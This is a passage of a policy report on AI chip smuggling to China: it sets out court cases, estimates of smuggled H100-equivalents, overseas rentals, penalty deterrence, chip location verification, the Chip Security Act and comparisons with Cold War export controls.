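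Some smuggling attempts fail before the purchase goes through. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three men accused of trying to buy 750 servers for $170 million, using false papers that named buyers in Thailand. One seller's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. When one of the men drafted a message looking for partners, another allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA."

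The cases stand at different stages:

| Case | Admitted in court | Still alleged | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston: Hsu and Hao Global | Smuggling and unlawful exports | | Guilty pleas in October 2025; Hsu's sentencing set for February 2026 |
| Houston: Gong and Yuan | | Relabelling chips and misleading officials | Arrested in late 2025 |
| Florida: Janford Realtor | | Exporting 400 A100s and attempting two more shipments | Four people charged in November 2025; still allegations in May 2026 |
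| Super Micro: Sun | Four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls | | Guilty plea on 8 October 2026 |
| Super Micro: Liaw | | Leading the $2.5 billion scheme | Pleaded not guilty; trial moved to March 2027 |

Sun's guilty plea, reported in China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), confirms that there was a conspiracy, but not that Liaw took part or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. The indictment says that most of the servers were diverted, but it explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025.

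The $160 million figure in the Houston case includes attempted exports. According to Epoch AI, Hsu's plea deal indicates that 1,776 chips arrived, which would have cost $44 million at about $25,000 each. The 400 old chips in the Florida shipments had the computing power of about 126 H100s, roughly a thousandth of what the Super Micro servers would provide if all of them got through.

### Estimating the total

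Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI, a research institute, made two estimates. One covers chips that leave the legal supply chain, and the other covers banned chips on sale in China. Both are in H100-equivalents, a unit that adjusts for how powerful each chip is, so one B200 counts as about two and a half H100s.

The first estimate starts from a list of alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for 111,000. The model then adjusts for allegations that may be wrong and chips that may never have arrived. In the model, between half and all of the Super Micro servers reach China, as do between none and all of the 50,000 chips that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting.

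The last step is to add undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's central assumption is that journalists and officials have detected a quarter of the total, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

A rough calculation, using the middle of each range, cuts the list from 282,000 to about 190,000. A further 20 percent discount for inaccurate reports leaves about 150,000. If that is a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. The institute's computer model, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from every range, gives a median of about 530,000.

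The detection rate affects the estimate most and has the weakest support. It rests partly on research into other crimes, which found that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. The rate for chip smuggling could easily be different. In the rough calculation, a rate of 80 percent would lower the total to about 190,000, and a rate of 10 percent would raise it to 1.5 million.

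The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 dealers in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. The estimate assumes 38 to 150 dealers that year, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, plus an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. The median result is about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two estimates gives 660,000, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

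The two results are close, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Both rely on some of the same cases, and their ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped even if one estimate had been badly wrong.

Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates do not independently confirm Epoch AI's newer figure, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for counting dealers.

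Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has to lie to Malaysian customs officers but has less reason to lie to Chinese ones, since China doesn't ban the trade. The missing $3.2 billion would have bought about 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents at the $18,000 to $25,000 each implied by the known cases. Malaysia alone would then account for a fifth to a quarter of the central estimate. But trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as one country recording where goods were made and the other recording where they were shipped from.

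Shipping documents give a much smaller number. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The count covers only six months of records and only chips named in the documents, so it would miss shipments by careful smugglers, who would leave the chips' names out.

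Prices also suggest that many chips get through. Epoch AI says smuggled chips may sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, while Bruchhausen reportedly charged Moscow up to ten times the manufacturer's price. The markup in China is probably smaller because many dealers compete for buyers, though the option of renting chips abroad must also limit what buyers will pay.

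### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without owning them by renting servers in a foreign data centre. Its engineers send software and data over the internet and download the finished AI model. The chips never enter China, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

Engineers can also carry the data by hand. Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was looking into the report.

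Until the November 2026 rule, such rentals were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Grunewald describes the case of Megaspeed, which reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. Megaspeed rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba also reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, which makes the arrangement hard to distinguish from owning the chips.

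Megaspeed is also the main example of how renting and smuggling can overlap. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Singapore's government began investigating the company in February 2025 and found insufficient evidence of a crime by its former chief executive, Alice Huang, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

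If Nvidia is right about the warehouses, Megaspeed should be removed from the rough sum of known cases above, which lowers the total from about 610,000 to about 430,000. But newer evidence points to a higher estimate. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Alice Huang helped to arrange shipments that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Its sources were two people who know her, and it is unclear how many of those chips were Megaspeed's.

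BIS (2026) said the November rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls. The rule regulates the supply and use of the chips rather than the rental contract. An exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre that will serve Chinese customers above the limit, and an owner needs one to start serving them later. Centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements could be challenged.

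The rule has at least two weak points. First, it depends on what the exporter knows, and Super Micro's alleged customer shows how a buyer can hide its real business. Second, the limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected centres. The very large clusters used to train leading models would be harder to hide.

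### What share of China's computing power?

How large smuggling is relative to the rest of China's supply depends on whether that supply includes rented chips. Epoch AI says the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known cases equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which puts the legal and domestic supply at about 1.2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of 2.8 million (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), including smuggled and rented chips. Subtracting the 452,000 smuggled chips that its analyst assumed leaves about 2.35 million, rented chips included.

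Adding Epoch AI's low, middle and high figures for smuggling to each of these totals gives the following shares:

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of computing power inside China | Share including chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% | 11% |
| 660,000 | 35% | 22% |
| 1.6 million | 57% | 41% |

The real uncertainty is wider, because the totals for legal and rented chips are also estimates. CNAS, using its lower count, estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of China's AI training capacity in 2024, with a possible range of 1 to 40 percent.

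The two totals also imply that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of more than a million H100s abroad. If so, smuggled and rented chips together supplied about 60 percent of their computing power. Grunewald says "almost half", a small difference for numbers this rough. By either figure, Chinese AI companies depend heavily on chips the United States has tried to keep from them.

Even so, smuggling has not brought China close to the United States in AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which would add about 3 percentage points. Epoch AI's later *Geopolitics of AI*, which used customs records and domestic production, found that about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 percent in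 the United States.

### What Nvidia and Beijing say

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. The company's position had shifted a year later, when a spokesperson told Gerut that Nvidia's own checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. The spokesperson also called diversion "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia does not service or support smuggled systems.

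The lack of support from Nvidia is a real handicap, and Soviet buyers had the same problem with their suppliers. But Chinese customers have kept paying well above the normal price, so they evidently manage without that support or get it from someone else.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it has lobbied to sell more chips to China legally.

China rejects the controls. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, told Gerut that the United States was stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. Selling the banned chips is legal in China, so dealers could advertise them and journalists could count the dealers.

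The Chinese government has been less willing to let in some chips that the United States allows. Nvidia designed a weaker model, the H20, to comply with the American limits, and China had bought almost $18 billion of them by April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence. The United States relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports, probably to help its own chipmakers.

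## Which lessons carry over to AI accelerators, and which do not?

The lessons about smuggling carry over best. Smugglers still use front companies, false papers and third countries, and officials still learn more from people than from forms. The Cold War is a poorer guide to how much buyers will gain from leaked goods, because Chinese companies can use advanced chips far better than Soviet factories used Western machines.

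Writers who compare the two cases disagree about whether the embargo worked. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes" it did. Lind and Mastanduno are more sceptical in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). They argue that control lists tend to grow until governments can't enforce them, that determined buyers get the goods anyway, and that the effort strains relations between allies. They expect these problems to be worse with China.

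The argument that control lists grow fits recent American policy better than it fits CoCom. The United States widened its chip controls in 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need. It has also loosened some rules, as it did for Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026. CoCom's list more than tripled around the start of the Korean War, but by 1976 it was about half as long as it had been during the war. Lists seem to grow in a crisis and can shrink when relations improve or sellers complain.

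### One document or thousands of chips

Soviet radar engineers needed only one set of the F-18 documents, so controls that let one set through would have failed even if they stopped all the others. AI accelerators are different because training a model takes a great deal of calculation. A company with half as many chips has to wait about twice as long or train a smaller model, so each chip that officials stop slows the buyer down or limits the model it can train. Chip controls can therefore still be useful even if a third of the chips get through.

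The best Cold War comparison for AI chip smuggling is with the Soviet chip factories, which needed thousands of machines and paid high prices for them. But a furnace could make chips for many years, while an AI chip falls behind newer models within a few. Chinese buyers therefore have to keep smuggling, which gives investigators more chances to catch them than they had with Toshiba Machine, which needed to deceive its government over only eight machines.

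Chinese firms can also make up for some of the shortage with weaker chips. Lind and Mastanduno quote an AI expert's estimate that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more H800s to match 1,000 H100s. The H800 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed to meet the first American limits. Using H800s costs more and takes more electricity, but Chinese firms have been willing to pay the extra cost.

The main counterargument is that chips are easy to smuggle. They are small, Nvidia sells them in huge numbers, and a buyer can resell them to almost anyone with a data centre. Lind and Mastanduno quote a report that chips can usually fit in a shoebox, so smugglers could bring in even the thousands that a modern supercomputer needs. By contrast, Toshiba Machine's largest models weighed at least 100 tonnes and were useful only to makers of very large propellers. The biggest alleged smuggling cases involve complete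 servers, which are bulkier than loose chips, but a crate of them looks much like any other crate of computer parts.

The argument from quantity also weakens once enough chips have arrived. The Houston smugglers alone delivered 1,776 chips, nearly enough for a small supercomputer, and Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled is hundreds of times larger. But these chips have many owners, and training a large model requires connected chips in one place. The size of the largest smuggled clusters would therefore be more informative than the total, but nobody has published a good estimate of it.

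Controls on chips also do little to protect finished models. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copied them would not need the thousands of chips used to train it. Such a theft would be much like that of the F-18 documents.

### When does a penalty deter?

Suppose a seller expects to make a profit *G* from an illegal sale and has a chance *p* of paying a penalty *F*. On average, the sale loses money if:

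*p* × *F* > *G*

In other words, the chance of being caught has to be greater than the profit divided by the penalty. Neither Toshiba Machine nor Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, has published the profit from its illegal sales, so the table below uses an assumed profit of 20 percent of the price.

| Case | Illegal sales | Assumed profit | Penalty | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
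|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine, court fine only | $28.1 million | $5.6 million | About $16,000 | No chance is high enough |
| Toshiba Machine, Japanese export ban | $28.1 million | $5.6 million | About $20 million in lost profit | 28% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million | $25 million | $252 million | 10% |

The sales figure for Toshiba Machine covers all eight milling machines. King's College London puts the cost of the export ban at over $100 million and equates it with 12 percent of the company's exports, so the figure probably measures lost sales. At the same 20 percent margin, the company would have lost about $20 million in profit. The company's actual margin hardly affects the comparison, because a higher margin would raise both the profit from the machines and the profit lost to the ban.

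The court fine was trivial. In *The Return of Export Controls*, Bown (2023) contrasts the courts' light punishment of Toshiba with the company's annual revenue of $17 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because the defendant was the much smaller Toshiba Machine, but that company's assumed profit on the machines was still hundreds of times the fine.

Toshiba Machine surely thought its chance of being caught was well below 28 percent, since Japanese officials believed what exporters told them. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the company had turned the Soviets down before, and changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling them similar machines. It also had little reason to expect the export ban, let alone American sanctions. A penalty can't deter a seller who doesn't expect it, though it may deter the next company.

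BIS announced the penalty against Applied Materials in February 2026. According to Gerut, the company had illegally shipped the equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. In 1980 the company had grown suspicious of Werner Bruchhausen's manager and helped to expose him. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, which is generally the most that American law allows in a civil case. At that limit, illegal sales lose money on average only if the chance of being caught is more than half the profit margin. The chance must therefore exceed 10 percent for a margin of 20 percent, or 25 percent for a margin of 50 percent.

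If a dealer buys chips at the normal price and sells them in China for one and a half to two times as much, the profit is a third to a half of the selling price. A fine of twice the selling price would deter the dealer if the chance of paying it were above roughly 17 to 25 percent. Epoch AI's central assumption is that officials and journalists detect a quarter of the smuggling, which would be just about enough if every detection led to a fine. The chance of paying a fine must be lower than that, because journalists can't fine anyone and many suspects are outside the United States.

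Front companies also have few assets to lose, so the people behind them have more to fear from prison than from a fine. Lind and Mastanduno cite a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that a Chinese or Russian buyer can set up a shell company in days, while officials may take years to uncover it.

Large companies have paid most of the penalties so far. Gerut counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over chip technology for China in the 12 months to May 2026. Applied Materials accounted for 60 percent of this. Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to pay BIS $95 million after admitting that employees had transferred its technology to a Chinese university. Neither case involved smuggled AI chips. The fines probably make big manufacturers more careful, but they may not deter dealers in Malaysia or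 Shenzhen.

### Pressure on third countries

During the Cold War, the United States slowed shipments to Sweden and Switzerland until they agreed to restrict re-exports, and later offered easier licensing to neutral countries with good controls. It now uses a similar mix of pressure and incentives in South-East Asia and the Persian Gulf. It put pressure on Malaysia and Singapore through the November 2026 licensing rule, but relied more on incentives with the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or the equivalent, to the Emirati company G42, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

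The Emirates are also a transit point for smugglers. David Rybicki, an export control lawyer quoted by Gerut, expects BIS to station agents there and in Turkey. Approving one trusted company does not stop other firms in the same country from reselling chips.

American leverage over these countries is strong in one respect. Swiss factories in the 1950s could find other suppliers for many goods, but a company that wants to rent out the best AI computing power has few alternatives to Nvidia. Nvidia can therefore apply pressure of its own. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia requires "neoclouds", companies that buy its chips and rent out their computing power, to name their customers and say how much each one needs. A company that refuses may get no chips. These checks would be stricter than Fairchild's, which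 required little more than a signed promise from Bruchhausen's manager.

But Malaysia has much more to lose by offending China than Austria had by offending the Soviet Union. The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) describes Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam as caught between export controls and their dependence on Chinese investment. Malaysia's permits and seizures show that it will cooperate up to a point. It will probably do more to stop false customs papers, which embarrass it, than to turn away Chinese customers who rent chips openly.

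### Informants and signals

Insiders exposed several of the best-known Cold War cases, including Toshiba Machine's, and suppliers' suspicions helped to stop Bruchhausen. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who give BIS credible information about smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The House had yet to vote on it. In the Toshiba Machine case, Kazuo Kumagai allegedly demanded money before he reported the milling machines to CoCom. A reward would have given him a reason to go to the authorities first, but defence lawyers could have used it to challenge his credibility.

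Unlike their predecessors, investigators can now also use an AI chip's response time to tell roughly where it is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip smuggled into China would take at least about 19 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A smuggler can't speed up the reply, and delaying it only makes the chip seem further away.

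Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system works partly like this. It combines signal delays with operating data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the system, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date and cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

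A location accurate to twenty miles is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. Location checks would also make the trick alleged in the Super Micro case much harder, because a dummy server with a real serial number on it can't produce the chip's cryptographic signature. But they don't show who is using the chip, so they don't help with rentals. Smugglers can also disconnect chips from the internet and still train models on them. BIS would then have to treat a missing response as a warning sign and find out whether the chip was broken, switched off or in China.

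### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would legally require such checks. It was not yet law as of 5 December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill along with two other measures, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

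Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of passing. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion would pass.

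As with Toshiba, a scandal helped the push for tighter controls. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that lawmakers thought legislation had become more likely after allegations that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Huang told senators on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though in May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of this.

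The bill has become more flexible since 2025. An August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required every covered chip to permit location verification before export, starting within a year. The text that a House committee approved in March 2026 keeps the one-year deadline but lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of check, including location signals and visits to the buyer. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the visits need only be "periodic" and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or with very little warning. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the advice is sound, because the Super Micro defendants allegedly had time to prepare a room of fake servers.

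In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could track the chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), the staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked about his account. The claim that tracking is infeasible looks weak, since Nvidia now plans to make some customers use Fleet Intelligence. It is more reasonable to question whether tracking will work against people who are trying to defeat it.

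Security is a more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the added functions could give attackers a new way into the computers that use the chips. The risk depends on the design, because a chip that only signs a number and returns it is much less exposed to attack than one that accepts commands from outside.

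Supporters reply that verification could allow more trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that BIS now has to choose between restricting exports broadly and accepting a lot of smuggling, and that officials would approve more sales if they could check where chips were. Nixon's policy in the 1970s similarly eased sales of mid-sized computers to the Soviet bloc but required sellers to visit the machines regularly. Verification would replace some of these visits, but an official would still have to decide what to do when a chip turns up in the wrong country.

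BIS will need more of those officials. The Trump administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, which Gerut says would double the export control workforce. That implies a little over 500 people now. In 1981, the Commerce Department had only about eight investigators and a handful of inspectors, though the modern figure covers more kinds of work. Congress has already given BIS an extra $44 million, partly for enforcement, and has provided for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. The servers in the Super Micro case alone were still worth more than five times the requested budget.

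Responsibility for export controls is also still divided among agencies, as it was in the 1980s. In 2025 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended combining BIS with sanctions and technology security offices from the Treasury and the Pentagon, because controls, enforcement and company checks were poorly coordinated.

### Suspicion of hidden functions

China has said Nvidia's chips might contain functions that work against their owners. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The next month its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches either and should not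 have them, because hackers would find a way to use them.

China's regulator presented no public evidence of a backdoor in Nvidia's chips, and China had another motive, since fear of American chips helps Chinese chipmakers. But the suspicion had some basis. In 1982 the CIA planned to supply the Soviets with chips that would pass inspection and fail later, and no buyer can check each of the tens of billions of transistors in a modern accelerator. Nvidia can't easily prove that its chips have no backdoor, so its customers have to rely on its reputation.

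Gus Weiss welcomed this kind of doubt about stolen goods, but with AI chips it also affects paying customers. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association raised this concern about the Chip Security Act, arguing that unproven security features could undermine "global trust" in American chips. A government in the Gulf might accept a chip that reports its location but refuse one that Washington could switch off. If it suspects that a location-reporting chip can also be switched off, it may buy from Huawei instead.

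Sabotage would also be harder to target now. The Bulgarians who bought tampered electronics from the FBI's Austrian dealer were unlikely to resell them to an innocent buyer, such as an American hospital. Smuggled AI chips pass through dealers in several countries, and any of them might sell a doctored chip to such a buyer. If even one buyer discovered the tampering, the damage to Nvidia could far outweigh the benefit of the operation.

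### A stronger rival and no CoCom

The Soviet Union got much of the technology it wanted but used it badly. Lind and Mastanduno mention managers of a Soviet chemical plant who made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning the valve three times. China has used foreign technology well in several industries. It started with foreign technology in both solar cells and lithium-ion batteries, and it now makes about 80 percent of the world's exported solar cells and supplies about 80 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries.

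This difference makes leakage more valuable to China than it was to the Soviet Union. The Stasi's records showed that stolen information helped most in industries that were already close to the West German level. Chinese AI companies are close to the leading American ones and already know how to use Nvidia's chips, so they can use a smuggled server at once. A Soviet factory that received a chip tester might have needed years to get good results from it.

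Lind and Mastanduno also suggest that the controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation. They cite Huawei's 2023 phone, which had an advanced chip made in China, and the AI company DeepSeek, whose R1 model rivalled American ones in January 2025 after training on fewer and weaker chips. Scarcity probably did encourage more efficient software, but the evidence is less convincing for hardware. China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before the controls, and smuggled and rented chips still seem to supply more than half of its AI companies' computing power. If the controls had mainly made China self-sufficient, its companies would not be paying such high prices for Nvidia's products.

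China can also retaliate, using economic leverage that the Soviet Union rarely matched. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China also supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and several other critical minerals, and has restricted exports of them in response to American controls. In 2025 the United States allowed sales of the H20 and of chip design software to resume, reportedly in return for easier access to minerals.

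The lack of a modern CoCom matters less for AI chips than for the machines that make them. American companies design nearly all the accelerators that China wants to smuggle, so Washington can control most sales by itself. But the best chipmaking machines come from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. CoCom's decisions took effect for all members at once, whereas the United States now negotiates with each government separately. Lind and Mastanduno describe how Chinese firms stockpiled lithography machines after Washington had announced its rules but before its partners had announced theirs.

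CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, can't maintain a common embargo because its 42 members include Russia and each decides for itself what to sell. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* therefore calls for a new CoCom with effective enforcement, which the original never had. The original's members also faced a nearby military threat, while the Netherlands does not see China as one. They had less money at stake, too. The Soviet Union accounted for 1.3 percent of Japan's trade in the late 1980s, while ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

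Congress is instead trying to pressure partner countries through the MATCH Act, the third measure attached to the defence bill. The act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give those countries 150 days to align their own rules. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. CoCom's European members objected to this kind of American authority over their companies throughout the Cold War, even though they had far less trade to lose than partner countries do now.
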